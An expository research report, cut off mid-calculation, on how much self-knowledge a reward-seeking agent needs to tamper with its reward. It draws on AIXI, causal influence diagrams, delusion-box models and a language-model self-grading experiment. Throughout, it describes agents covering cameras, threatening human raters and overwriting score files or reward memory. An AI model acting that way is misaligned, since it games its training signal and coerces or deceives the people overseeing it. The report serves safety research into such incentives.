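# How much an agent must know about itself to interfere with its own reward

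## The question, the agents and the reward chain

Reinforcement learning is a way to build artificial agents without specifying the right behaviour step by step. The designers give the agent a number, the reward, after it acts, and the agent learns or plans to collect as much reward as it can. The method works as intended only while high reward goes together with a job done well. An agent can sometimes break that connection by acting on the equipment or people that produce the reward, and so collect reward without doing the job. Researchers call this wireheading or reward tampering. Everitt and Hutter (2016) described it as a problem of incentives, in which a generally intelligent reinforcement-learning agent gets the most reward by shortcutting the sensor that delivers it.

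The word "wireheading" recalls a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner let a rat push a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) treats this as the original case. The rat knew nothing about electrodes or its own brain. It only had to learn that something it wanted followed a push of the bar.

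This report assesses the claim that a reward-seeking agent needs no model of its own computation to interfere with its reward. According to the claim, it is enough for the agent to have a model of one link it can change in the chain that produces the reward, such as a camera, a button, a rater or a score file. If this is true, people deciding how carefully to guard a reward signal cannot assume it is safe from a system that doesn't know what it is or how it runs.

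An agent may not need to understand itself to rig its reward. The argument that it must assumes that the agent has to understand its reward mechanism, and that this mechanism is part of the agent. Both assumptions are doubtful. Changing the result of a process only requires knowing one place where an action affects it. A person can turn up the heating by holding an ice cube against the thermostat, with no idea how the boiler works. And much of the machinery behind a reward is usually outside the agent, even though reward seems internal, as pleasure is to an animal. The second assumption is still partly right, because a few parts of the mechanism are inside the agent, such as the rule by which a reward changes its later behaviour.

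### A robot, a camera and a score file

A camera films a cleaning robot and the office floor around it. In another room, a rater watches the video and presses a button whenever the floor looks clean. Each press writes a 1 to a score file. If a minute passes without a press, the software writes a 0. At the end of each minute, the robot's reward input reads the number in the file, and that number is the robot's reward.

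The reward chain is the sequence of physical and computational steps from the state of the world to that number: floor, camera, picture, rater, button, file, reward input. A manipulable link is a step in the chain that the robot's actions can change. If the robot has an arm, the camera is probably a manipulable link. Whether the file is one depends on the network and on who set the permissions. A reward intervention is an action that raises the reward received by changing a link in the chain, without doing the intended task. Examples include taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, threatening the rater, and writing a 1 into the file. Ordinary cleaning also leads the rater to press the button, but it does so by making the floor clean.

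### Agents, percepts and AIXI

The formal theory reduces this to an agent and an environment that take turns. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, such as a motor command, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (what the robot's own sensors pick up) and a reward. The agent chooses each action based on all earlier actions and percepts, and it aims to maximize the sum of its rewards up to a horizon, the last cycle whose reward counts. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a reason for putting the reward on the environment's side: people will eventually be the environment that the agent deals with, and they want to dictate what is good. In the theory, the rater is therefore part of the world that the agent predicts and acts on, just as the floor is.

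If the agent knew its environment exactly, the best action would be a matter of calculation. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's answer for the case where it does not. It is an ideal agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The first statement of the idea came in 2000 from Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, where the agent still had the name AIξ and the reward was "credit". The definition fits on one line, here in the notation that Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use:

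$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \dots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that represents one possible environment. When a universal computer *U* runs *q* with the actions *a* as input, it outputs observations *o* and rewards *r*. A program of length ℓ(*q*) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so each extra bit halves the weight. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches the history so far and the future under consideration. The square bracket adds up the rewards from the current cycle *k* to the horizon *m*. The alternating maxima and sums describe how the agent plans. It chooses the best action, averages over the percepts that might follow, chooses the best action given each of those, and so on up to the horizon.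 The programs with nonzero weight form the agent's hypothesis class.

A toy case with two programs shows the calculation. Under program A, the robot receives reward 1 in every cycle in which it sweeps and 0 when it mops. Under program B, the rewards are reversed. A is 10 bits long and B is 12 bits long (both lengths are invented). Their weights are therefore 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹², a ratio of four to one, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The horizon is three cycles.

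- Sweep first. If A is true, the robot receives 1, goes on sweeping and ends with 3. If B is true, it receives 0, which rules out A, and it mops twice and ends with 2. The expected total is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8.
- Mop first. By the same steps, the robot ends with 2 if A is true and 3 if B is true. The expected total is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2.

AIXI sweeps. If it then receives a reward of 0, program A no longer matches the history and drops out of the sum, so AIXI mops from then on.

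AIXI cannot always correct a wrong first choice. In a pair of environments that Hutter calls HeavenHell, the first action fixes every later reward at 1 if the choice was right and 0 if it was wrong. With the weights and horizon above, sweeping has an expected total of 2.4 and mopping 0.6, so AIXI sweeps again, and if B is the true environment it receives nothing for the rest of its run. Hutter uses the pair to show that no single agent can do well in both environments. AIXI makes ideal use of its evidence and prior weights, but its first guesses can still be wrong.

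The most important feature of the formula for this question is that a program stays in the sum if its output matches the robot's actual percepts, however it produces that output. One program might calculate the reward from the dirt on a simulated floor, another from the contents of a simulated score file. As long as both match, both remain, and their relative weights depend only on their lengths. AIXI maximises the reward it receives, whatever the source.

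### The line between agent and world

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two machines joined by two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot reach, so the environment can affect the agent only through the next percept. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind from body. AIXI acts on the world from outside, and no event in the world can overwrite its policy. Demski and Garrabrant compare such an agent to a man playing a video game, who sees only the screen and touches only the controller. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

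An agent like the cleaning robot is usually called embedded, because it is a physical part of the environment it reasons about. The robot's processor is in the same building as the rater, and a spilled bucket could ruin it. Demski and Garrabrant add that an embedded agent is smaller than its environment, is made of the same kind of parts, can reason about itself, and has no clearly defined input and output channels.

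AIXI is not in its own hypothesis class, for two reasons. First, each program in AIXI's formula receives the actions as input and has to produce only the percepts, so no hypothesis has to explain where the actions come from. Second, AIXI is uncomputable, while every environment in the class is computable. Finding AIXI's next action would require knowing the output of every program, and no algorithm can determine that in general, because some programs run forever without producing anything more. If an environment in the class contained an exact working copy of AIXI, running that environment would compute AIXI, which is impossible. A hypothesis can include a physical machine that behaves roughly like AIXI, but not AIXI itself. As Wyeth and Hutter put it, the history of AIXI's interaction comes from a process outside the class.

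People disagree about which of the two reasons is the serious one. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that the fault lies in the Cartesian set-up and that uncomputability is beside the point. Hutter had already constructed a computable variant, AIXI*tl*, which does at least as well as any agent of bounded length *l* and time *t* per cycle, but its computation time is of the order of *t* · 2^*l*. According to the essay, such a program would still have to run on a physical machine, and its surroundings could affect that machine drastically in ways the program's hypotheses leave out. Later work has loosened both restrictions. Wyeth and Hutter describe reflective AIXI, whose hypothesis class is widened to include more powerful machines, so that the agent and its environments are equally hard to compute; Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment; and their own joint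 AIXI, which treats actions and percepts as products of the same rules.

The original AIXI is still the useful version here, because its hypotheses exclude AIXI itself entirely. If an agent needed an accurate model of its own computation to interfere with its reward, AIXI could never do it. But the boundary between agent and environment is at the reward input, the end of the chain, so the floor, the camera, the rater, the button and the file are all part of the environment, which AIXI can model.

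### Three things the robot might know

Here, a cleaning robot's "belief" about something means only that the robot's predictions, and through them its choices, depend on that thing.

A channel model is a set of beliefs about how some link in the reward chain affects the reward the agent receives. The robot might predict that it will receive a reward of 1 whenever the lens faces a photograph of a clean floor, or that it will receive one whenever the file holds a 1. Either belief is enough to make that link useful to the robot if it can also reach the link, even if it doesn't understand the rest of the chain. A robot with the belief about the lens may not know that the rater or the file exists.

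If a second robot in the office has its own camera and file, the first robot might know that files determine rewards and still write its 1 into the wrong one. To choose the right file, it needs locating knowledge, in this case the belief that file 2, not file 1, determines its own reward. This belief refers to the robot itself but requires little self-knowledge. The robot can hold it without knowing anything about how it computes its actions, and could acquire it by noticing that its reward changes when file 2 does. AIXI hardly needs locating knowledge as a separate item. Every program in its sum outputs the percepts of this one agent, so a program that ties the reward to file 2 already specifies which file determines AIXI's reward.

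A robot with a self-model, by contrast, would believe that its actions come from a program running on the processor under its left panel, that a reward of 1 makes the action it has just taken more likely next time, and that a certain block of memory holds what it has learned. These beliefs would let it consider editing the learning rule or protecting the memory. They would not help it tamper with the camera, because it could know all of its own wiring without knowing that it was being filmed.

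In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) made two separate assumptions about AIXI-like agents: the agent may alter its own inputs, which they called the delusion box, and the environment may read and write the agent's code, which they called mortality. This distinction, which concerns what can be changed, roughly corresponds to the one between channel model and self-model, which concerns what the agent knows.

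A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* questioned how much an agent must know about its own hardware, asking whether nobody was intelligent before neuroscience. One could also ask how much an agent must know about itself to tamper with its reward. People drank alcohol and took opium for thousands of years before anyone knew about receptors.

### Early remarks on the reward source

The worry that such an agent would interfere with its reward source is nearly as old as AIXI. In the closing discussion of his 2003 article, Hutter wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents may raise their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human "teachers". He thought this was a problem with any intelligence superior to ours, not just AIXI. Where there are no people to manipulate, for example where the reward serves the agent's survival, AIXI might "directly hack into its reward feedback".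 But Hutter expected it to resist, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long run. He wrote that most people stay away from hard drugs for a similar reason.

In 2005 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that AIXI could find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

Hutter's expectation of restraint depends on AIXI valuing its survival, but his formula has no term for survival. Staying in operation is worth something to AIXI only for the rewards it brings before the horizon, so the comparison with drugs holds if hacking cuts those rewards short and fails if the hacked reward keeps coming. A later paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, treats it as settled that AIXI will end up hacking its reward, and says that AIXI cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks, given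 its "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". Hutter mentions that the agent would need a high level of intelligence to interfere with its reward, but does not mention any need for it to understand its own workings.

### What a judge has to find out

To decide whether a particular agent's ignorance of itself would stop it from interfering with its reward channel, one must answer several questions. Their order matters, because a clear "no" to an early question can make the later ones unnecessary.

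1. What are the links in this agent's reward chain, and which of them can its actions change?
2. If the agent has a correct model of such a link and maximises reward, does it use the link, and under what conditions does it leave it alone?
3. Can the agent learn from its own percepts that its reward comes from the link, and from which one, when the intended task and the link have so far always agreed?
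4. Does an inability to represent itself hold the agent back, or does it only make the agent careless of its own hardware, as in the "anvil problem" of an agent that sees no harm in dropping an anvil on its own head?
5. Which interventions do require a self-model?
6. Does the agent pursue reward at all? Knowing how to get it is one thing and wanting it another.
7. How can one test a system that is already running for knowledge of its reward channel?

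## Laying out the chain and finding the links an agent can change

Between the office floor and the robot's reward number there are several places where something can go wrong, and the simplest formal description lumps them into one function. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter consider an agent that takes a single action, which changes the state *s* of its environment. A principal, such as a chess judge, observes the state and issues an inner reward *ř*, equal to the true utility of that state. The agent never sees *ř*. It receives the observed reward *r*:

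$$r = d_s(\check{r})$$

Here *d*ₛ is the self-delusion function. If nobody has interfered, it returns the inner reward unchanged. If the agent has altered its reward sensor to always report 1, the function returns 1 whatever the judge decides. *d*ₛ is part of the environment's state, like the position of the chess pieces, despite the word "self" in its name. An agent that can predict how its moves change the board can predict in the same way how its actions change the sensor.

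Everitt and Hutter used four versions of the function in a toy model with rewards from −3 to 3. The table shows what each version does to three inner rewards.

| Self-delusion | Rule | Inner reward 2 | Inner reward −1 | Inner reward −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (identity) | *r* = *ř* | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Inversion | *r* = −*ř* | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Bad | *r* = −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Good | *r* = 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

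The good delusion gives the maximum reward in every case, so an agent can benefit from it while knowing nothing about the task. Inversion benefits only an agent that does badly, and most of all one that does as badly as possible, so to exploit it the agent must at least know how to fail. The cleaning robot's rewards are only 0 and 1, but the same types occur. A photograph of a clean floor over the lens makes the reward a constant 1. A dust cloth over the lens makes it a constant 0, because the rater never sees a clean floor. The cloth changes the chain but lowers the reward, so it is not a reward intervention.

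The reinforcement-learning agent that Everitt and Hutter describe ranks its actions by expected observed reward. For each state that might follow an action, it averages the rewards it expects there and weights that average by the probability of the state:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \Big( \sum_{r} r \cdot B(r \mid s) \Big)$$

*B*(*s* | *a*) is the probability the agent gives to state *s* after action *a*, and *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability it gives to reward *r* in that state. If the robot expects sweeping to leave the floor clean with probability 0.9, and expects a reward of 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, sweeping is worth 0.9. If it expects a taped photograph to stay in place with probability 0.98, and expects the same rewards for success and failure, taping is worth 0.98, so the robot chooses taping. The formula includes neither the inner reward nor anything about how the agent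 computes its choices.

When Everitt and Hutter ran such an agent in their toy model, it always picked a state with the good delusion and received a reward of 3. This is weak evidence about real agents, because the agent could move straight to any of the 20 states and its builders had given it correct beliefs about what each delusion did to the reward.

The single function also doesn't show where the interference happens. The chess judge sees the board directly, but the robot's rater sees the floor through a camera. To fit the robot into the scheme, *ř* has to be the rating the floor would get from a rater standing in the room, and *d*ₛ has to cover the camera, the rater, the button and the file together. Taping the lens, frightening the rater and editing the file are then all represented by the same constant function, although they require different abilities and different safeguards.

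### Drawing the chain as a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows each step separately. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2019) uses these diagrams to study when an agent has a reason to interfere with its reward. A square node stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for a reward it tries to maximise, and a circle for anything else that can vary. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first may affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides. A separate set of probabilities specifies how strongly each node depends on the ones that point to it.

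For one minute of the robot's work, a simple diagram has two routes from the action to the reward:

- action → floor → picture → press → file → reward
- action → lens → picture → press → file → reward

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. So something can be an instrumental goal only if it sits on a directed path from a decision to a reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) made this precise in *Agent Incentives* for diagrams with one decision. They proved that such a diagram allows an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X if and only if some directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward.

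The definition behind that theorem uses a thought experiment in which the agent can choose how its decision affects X while everything else stays as its best decision leaves it. The agent has an incentive to control X if, under every optimal policy, this choice would change the expected reward. In a new version of the robot example, the floor starts dirty and the photograph is certain to stay in place. Taping is worth 1 and sweeping 0.9, so taping is optimal.

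- Leave everything as taping leaves it, but set the lens to the condition sweeping would leave it in, which is uncovered. The rater sees a dirty floor and the reward drops from 1 to 0. The robot has an incentive to control the lens.
- Leave everything as taping leaves it, but set the floor to the condition sweeping would leave it in. The photograph still covers the lens, so the reward stays at 1. The robot has no incentive to control the floor.

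The lens and the floor both lie on a path from action to reward, but with these numbers only the lens matters to the robot. Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to rule out an instrumental goal. *Agent Incentives* adds that a diagram cannot compare the strength of two incentives.

The criterion separates incentives from side effects. The robot's wheels may wear down the carpet under every optimal policy, but if no path leads from the carpet to the reward, the robot has no incentive to wear it down. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives the same graphical test for intention, in which an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a path leads from its decision to the outcome and from the outcome to its utility.

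An absent path is the strongest result a diagram offers because, if the diagram is correct, it holds however capable the agent becomes. But a diagram can omit a path that exists. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. Before anyone found the bug, even a careful designer would have drawn no arrow from the player's moves to the program that keeps the score. Similarly, someone has to check the network before relying on a diagram in which the cleaning robot can't write to the file.

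### Tampering with the reward function or with its inputs

The score file lies on the first route as well as the second. An honest robot also wants the file to hold a 1, and gets it there by cleaning. The path test on its own therefore doesn't distinguish wanted influence from unwanted influence. To make the distinction, Everitt and colleagues give the mechanisms separate nodes from the things that pass through them:

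$$O_t = O(S_t;\, \Theta^O_t) \qquad R_t = R(S_t;\, \Theta^R_t)$$

*S*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, and the parameter Θᴼ describes how that state produces the observation *O*ₜ. The parameter Θᴿ describes the implemented reward function, which turns information about the state into a number. In the full model, the observation is the only information about the state that the reward function receives. The designers hope that Θᴿ matches an intended rule, Θᴿ∗. A path from an action through Θᴿ to the reward is a possible reason for reward-function tampering, and a path through Θᴼ is a possible reason for input tampering.

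They illustrate both with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want to give +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. In the first version, two floor tiles hold the reward values for rocks and diamonds, and stepping on a tile flips its value between −1 and +1. The optimal standard agent sets both to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it receives 2 instead of the intended 0. In the second version, the values are fixed, but the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can visit a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture stuck to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then visiting the goal area, where the reward function counts them.

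In the office, the rater and the software that records the presses make up the implemented reward function, and the picture is its input. Taping a photograph to the lens is input tampering. Threatening the rater changes the function. Writing a 1 into the file replaces the function's output, which Everitt and colleagues group with changes to the function. A camera that films a photograph still shows what is in front of it, so in defining input tampering they judge the input's accuracy by its relation to the features the task is about, here the dirt on the floor, rather than to the whole state of the world.

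An agent has a reason not to tamper with an input that it also relies on. If the robot steered by the same camera that the rater watches, a second path would run from the camera to the reward through the robot's later actions. Putting a photograph over the lens would blind the robot, so it would have a reason to keep the picture accurate. But the rater's camera is separate from the robot's sensors, so the robot loses no information by covering it.

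Which label applies depends on what the designers regard as the reward function, and Everitt and colleagues point out that a plain model of states, actions and rewards does not include this information. Designers can use the labels to choose a remedy, such as having the agent score future outcomes with its present reward function. The robot doesn't need the labels, because if it believes a threat will bring a reward, it can act on that belief without any view on whether the rater is an input or a function.

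### What kind of agent can follow a path

The arrows in a diagram describe the world, so a path through the lens exists even if the robot has never noticed the camera. Everitt and colleagues expect the instrumental goals they find to matter mainly for systems capable enough to use them, but they leave open what type of agent that takes. They write that it might need advanced causal reasoning, or that there might be other ways, since "competence often precedes comprehension", a phrase they credit to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They also don't say that the agent must understand its own workings.

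An experiment with language models shows what one of the other ways might look like. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) starts from a distinction close to the one above, between task-focused actions, which change what the reward function observes only by changing the state of the world, and wireheading actions, which change the observation directly. In the simplest case, the model writes an answer and then grades it between 0 and 1, and the grade is its reward. A grade of 1 always gives the maximum reward, however bad the answer is.

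They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on sentiment classification, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries. In one condition, the models graded their own work and the grade set the reward. In another, they graded themselves in the same way, but an external measure set the reward. In the first condition, Llama's reward on summaries climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. The average grade on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by about 0.55 when it did not. More than half of the excess was therefore ordinary overconfidence unrelated to the reward, and the rest came from the link between grade and reward.

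Africa and Ting explain the result by saying that a model can choose the top grade once it learns that grades cause rewards. But the training method makes an output more likely whenever its reward beats a running average, so high grades can spread even if the model has no belief about where rewards come from. The experiment measured the model's grades but not its beliefs. An agent may need less than a channel model to arrive at an intervention by trial and error, though it needs at least a belief about what will follow to plan one before trying it.

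### Six places to interfere, and the term "wirehead-vulnerable"

The rater, the camera and the file are all outside the robot. Many real systems compute part of the reward on board, and Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, list the places where such an agent could interfere:

1. the reward signal, the number itself;
2. the reward function, the rule that produces the number;
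3. the observation signal, the current sensor reading;
4. the observation mapping, which turns states of the world into readings;
5. the belief, the agent's present estimate of the state of the world;
6. the belief update, the rule by which it revises that estimate.

Which of these links are worth changing depends on how the reward is computed. If the reward doesn't depend on the agent's observations, only the first two are worth changing. If the agent computes its reward from what it observes, the observation signal and mapping become worth changing too. For example, a cleaning robot that loses reward for each bit of dirt it sees can gain by shutting its eyes. Designers can prevent this by basing the reward on the robot's beliefs, because shutting its eyes doesn't convince it that the dirt is gone, but then the belief and the update rule become worth changing.

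Majha and colleagues tested the first four in AIXIjs, a simulator that approximates AIXI by searching over possible futures. The agent moved around grids between 7 and 20 squares wide, each with one blue square that permanently changed one of the four items when the agent stepped on it. In the version for the reward signal, stepping on the blue square replaced every later reward with roughly 10¹⁶. Agents consistently chose the blue square only when they searched far enough ahead.

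Some of the blue squares in these runs rewrote what the paper treats as the agent's internal parts, but the agent needed no model of its own program to use them. It only planned to walk to a square after which rewards would be high. The designers had put those squares in the environment, though, so the runs don't show how an agent would find a way to change an internal part that no square controls.

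In the same paper, Majha and colleagues classify agents by what their actions can affect. A dualistic agent's actions affect only the state of the world in the diagram. Any other agent is partially embedded. For a given environment, they compare the partially embedded agent's set of policies with the dualistic agent's. The partially embedded agent is wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets differ in every environment where neither contains all possible policies. It is strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the sets have no policy in common, which they interpret as an agent that always wireheads, not just sometimes. They say it is unclear how to tell the two kinds apart reliably.

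These definitions depend on the agent's access and behaviour, not its knowledge. They also depend on where the modeller draws the line between state and observation, which Majha and colleagues call a difficult modelling choice and do not fully settle. They hold that an agent acting only on the state does not wirehead. If the modeller counts the score file as part of the state, a robot that writes a 1 into it is dualistic and does not wirehead. If the file is a separate reward node, the same action makes the robot partially embedded. The first classification should not reassure anyone judging a real system.

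### What the robot must believe about each link

For an agent that plans, one belief is enough to interfere at a given link. The table lists that belief for each step where the robot might interfere, along with what the robot doesn't need to know.

| Link | What the robot must believe | What it need not know |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | When the lens faces a photograph of a clean floor, my reward is 1. | That a rater, a button or a file exists |
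| Rater | When I threaten the person in the other room, my reward is 1. | That the person watches a video or presses anything |
| Button | When this button goes down, my reward is 1. | Who normally presses it, and why |
| Score file | When file 2 holds a 1 at the end of the minute, my reward is 1. | What normally writes to the file |
| Reward input | When this memory cell holds a 1, my reward is 1. | Where the number normally comes from |

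Each belief connects a condition of one link directly to the reward, without including the steps in between. Suppose the rater mistakes the photograph for the real floor 95 times in 100 and then remembers to press 98 times in 100, and the file and the reward input never fail. A robot that knew each step could multiply these figures to predict a reward with probability 0.93, but it could also believe that taped lenses lead to a reward with that probability without knowing any of the steps.

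The word "my" in the table refers to the reward the robot receives, not to the program that chooses its actions. To change the file, the robot also needs locating knowledge, which is why that row specifies file 2. It must also write to the file at the right time, because the 0 that follows a minute without a press would erase a 1 it wrote earlier.

Access without the belief is not enough either. A robot that can write to the file but doesn't believe the file affects its reward has no reward-based reason to change it. For each link, a judge should therefore record whether the agent's actions can reach it and whether the agent could hold the belief in its row.

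### When the link is inside the robot

The last row is the difficult one. The reward input is a circuit inside the robot's casing, and the memory cell it fills sits beside the program that chooses the robot's actions, so a belief about this cell looks like a self-model. Majha and colleagues similarly write that if a cleaning agent keeps its reward in memory and is sophisticated enough to introspect and modify itself, it might find the address and overwrite the reward.

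An agent can find the cell without recognising it as part of itself. Suppose the robot's arm once bridged two contacts on a panel and a reward of 1 followed. The robot can plan to bridge them again while treating the panel like furniture, without having to believe that the program doing the planning runs behind it. Olds and Milner's rat was in this position. It knew about the bar, but not that the wire ended in its brain.

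How to classify the cell also depends on where one draws the agent's boundary, though the physical circuit is the same wherever it is drawn. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* places the reward in the environment, as does Hutter's 2003 article. Everitt and colleagues note that people often count the reward process as part of the agent.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nothing in a system settles where the agent ends and its environment begins. They borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the world depending on the activity. For a learning program built on a neural network, one can draw the line around the whole network or around only its last few layers. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) shows that if a step that processes the observations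 can count as either agent or environment, the best achievable value of each action will in general differ between the two descriptions. Many learning algorithms behave the same under both, because the line is only a way of describing them.

The same holds for the robot's memory cell. If the agent includes everything inside the casing, the belief in the last row is about the robot's own hardware and counts as a self-model consisting of one fact. If the agent is only the program that chooses actions, the cell is an external link, like the file. The robot makes the same prediction and bridges the same contacts in both cases. The narrower definition is safer for someone deciding what to guard, because a component that counts as part of the agent is easily left off the list of links.

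Moving the line around the agent helps less when the designers compute the reward from the robot's beliefs. The link the robot could change is then the estimate of the world it uses to choose its actions, and a line that excluded this estimate would exclude much of the agent. A convenient lever, such as a blue square that altered the robot's beliefs, would still let it gain reward without understanding itself, though Majha and colleagues did not test one. Without a lever, the robot would have to work out which part of its memory holds the estimate and what to write there, which is knowledge of its own computation wherever the line is drawn.

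## Calculating when an agent uses such a link: the delusion box

A robot that can reach a link in its reward chain, and believes that the link affects its reward, may still leave it alone because it doubts that tampering will work or because it already earns nearly full reward by cleaning. Ring and Orseau calculated how AIXI-like agents would weigh these considerations. They gave the agents an imaginary device, the delusion box, that lets an agent rewrite its percepts before it receives them.

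Ring and Orseau introduced the box with a more ordinary example of a flawed reward. A designer who wants a robot to explore might reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, but the robot will soon find that driving in circles earns the most reward. They thought that an intelligent agent in the real world would probably also find shortcuts through its own inputs, because it would have a lot of control over its immediate surroundings.

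### A box between the world and the agent

The agents in the paper are generalised versions of AIXI that can have any prior ρ over computable environments, not only the one based on program length. Each agent also has a utility function *u*, which gives every possible history a number, and a horizon function *w*, which sets how much a utility counts depending on when it arrives. Two equations give the value of a plan:

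$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) = w(t, |h|)\, u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

Here *h* is a history of actions and percepts, |*h*| is its length, *ha* is the same history with the action *a* added, and *t* is the step at which the agent is planning. The letter *o* stands for the whole percept, including the reward. As in AIXI's formula, the agent averages over possible percepts and picks the best action at each step. The second equation adds the utility at the current step, weighted by the horizon function. For the reward-seeking agent, *u* is the latest reward, a number between 0 and 1, and *w* gives equal weight to rewards up to a fixed number of steps ahead and zero weight to later ones.

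To add the box, Ring and Orseau split the environment in two. The inner environment contains everything the agent's ordinary actions affect, and it sends out a percept *o*ᵉ. The box applies a function *d* to this percept, and the agent receives the result, *o* = *d*(*o*ᵉ). Each of the agent's actions also has two parts:

$$a = \langle d,\, a^e \rangle$$

At each step, the agent sends a program to the box and an ordinary action, such as sweeping, to the inner environment, which cannot read the program. The box starts with a program that changes nothing. Ring and Orseau's agent directly writes the function the box applies at every step, whereas the agent in Everitt and Hutter's later model changes the function by moving to another state.

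In the office, the box could be a relay in the wall that sends the robot its percepts by radio and runs programs the robot loads by radio. One program passes everything on unchanged, and another replaces the reward with 1 but changes nothing else. Each action combines one of these programs with one of two ways of working on the floor, so the robot has four actions. The rewards in the table are invented.

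| Action | Program for the relay | Work on the floor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | Pass everything on | Sweep | 0.5 |
| *a*₂ | Pass everything on | Mop | 0.3 |
| *a*₃ | Set the reward to 1 | Sweep | 1 |
| *a*₄ | Set the reward to 1 | Mop | 1 |

Ring and Orseau's agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. To the robot, *a*₃ is another action, like turning left. If the robot predicts that a reward of 1 will follow *a*₃, it has a channel model good enough to plan with, even if it does not know there is a relay in the wall. The box is outside the agent in the formalism too, since it changes the inputs before they reach the agent's sensors.

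### The condition for the reward-seeking agent

An agent certain that the box existed would program it to produce a constant reward of 1, because no plan can bring more. An uncertain agent has to compare two values. Let P(DB) be the probability it gives to environments that contain a delusion box, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects if a box exists but the agent doesn't use it. All values below are averages per step.

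If the agent tries to use the box and the box exists, it receives 1 at every step. If the box doesn't exist, it receives something, and in the worst case 0. The value of using the box is therefore at least

$$v(\text{yes}) \ge P(DB) \cdot 1 + (1 - P(DB)) \cdot 0 = P(DB)$$

If the agent leaves the box alone and the box exists, it receives *r̄* on average. If there is no box, its ordinary work brings at most 1. The value of leaving the box alone is at most

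$$v(\text{no}) \le P(DB) \cdot \bar{r} + (1 - P(DB)) \cdot 1 = 1 - P(DB)(1 - \bar{r})$$

The agent certainly uses the box once the lower bound on using it exceeds the upper bound on leaving it alone:

$$P(DB) > 1 - P(DB)(1 - \bar{r})$$

Adding P(DB)(1 − *r̄*) to both sides gives P(DB)(2 − *r̄*) > 1, and so

$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

Ring and Orseau wrote both bounds as strict inequalities. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard restated them with ≥ and ≤, as above. His version also covers an agent that receives nothing when its attempt fails, and the threshold stays the same.

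If the robot's work earns no reward (*r̄* = 0), it uses the box by the time P(DB) passes 0.5. The threshold rises to 1/1.5, or about 0.67, if the work earns 0.5 on average, and to 1/1.1, or about 0.91, if it earns 0.9. As *r̄* approaches 1, so does the threshold, because a robot that already gets full reward for cleaning gains nothing from the relay.

Above the threshold, using the box is worth more than leaving it alone. With *r̄* = 0.9 and P(DB) = 0.95, for example, using it is worth at least 0.95 and leaving it alone at most 0.905. With P(DB) = 0.8, using it is worth at least 0.8 and leaving it alone at most 0.92, so the bounds don't determine which is better. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, which is why Ring and Orseau wrote that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point.

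### What a single attempt costs

An agent can have good reason to use the box long before it reaches the threshold, because both bounds are biased against the box. The bound on leaving it alone assumes that the robot would get full reward for its work in a world without a box. The bound on using it assumes that a failed attempt brings no reward for the rest of the horizon. But the value equations assume that the robot takes the best action at every later step, so a robot that tries *a*₃, receives 0 and concludes that there is no relay can go back to sweeping.

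The following calculation uses invented numbers and doesn't come from Ring and Orseau. The robot plans over 100 steps. Its work brings an average reward of 0.5 per step, whether or not a box exists. The robot can find out whether the box works by trying it once, and if the attempt fails, it gets zero reward for that step.

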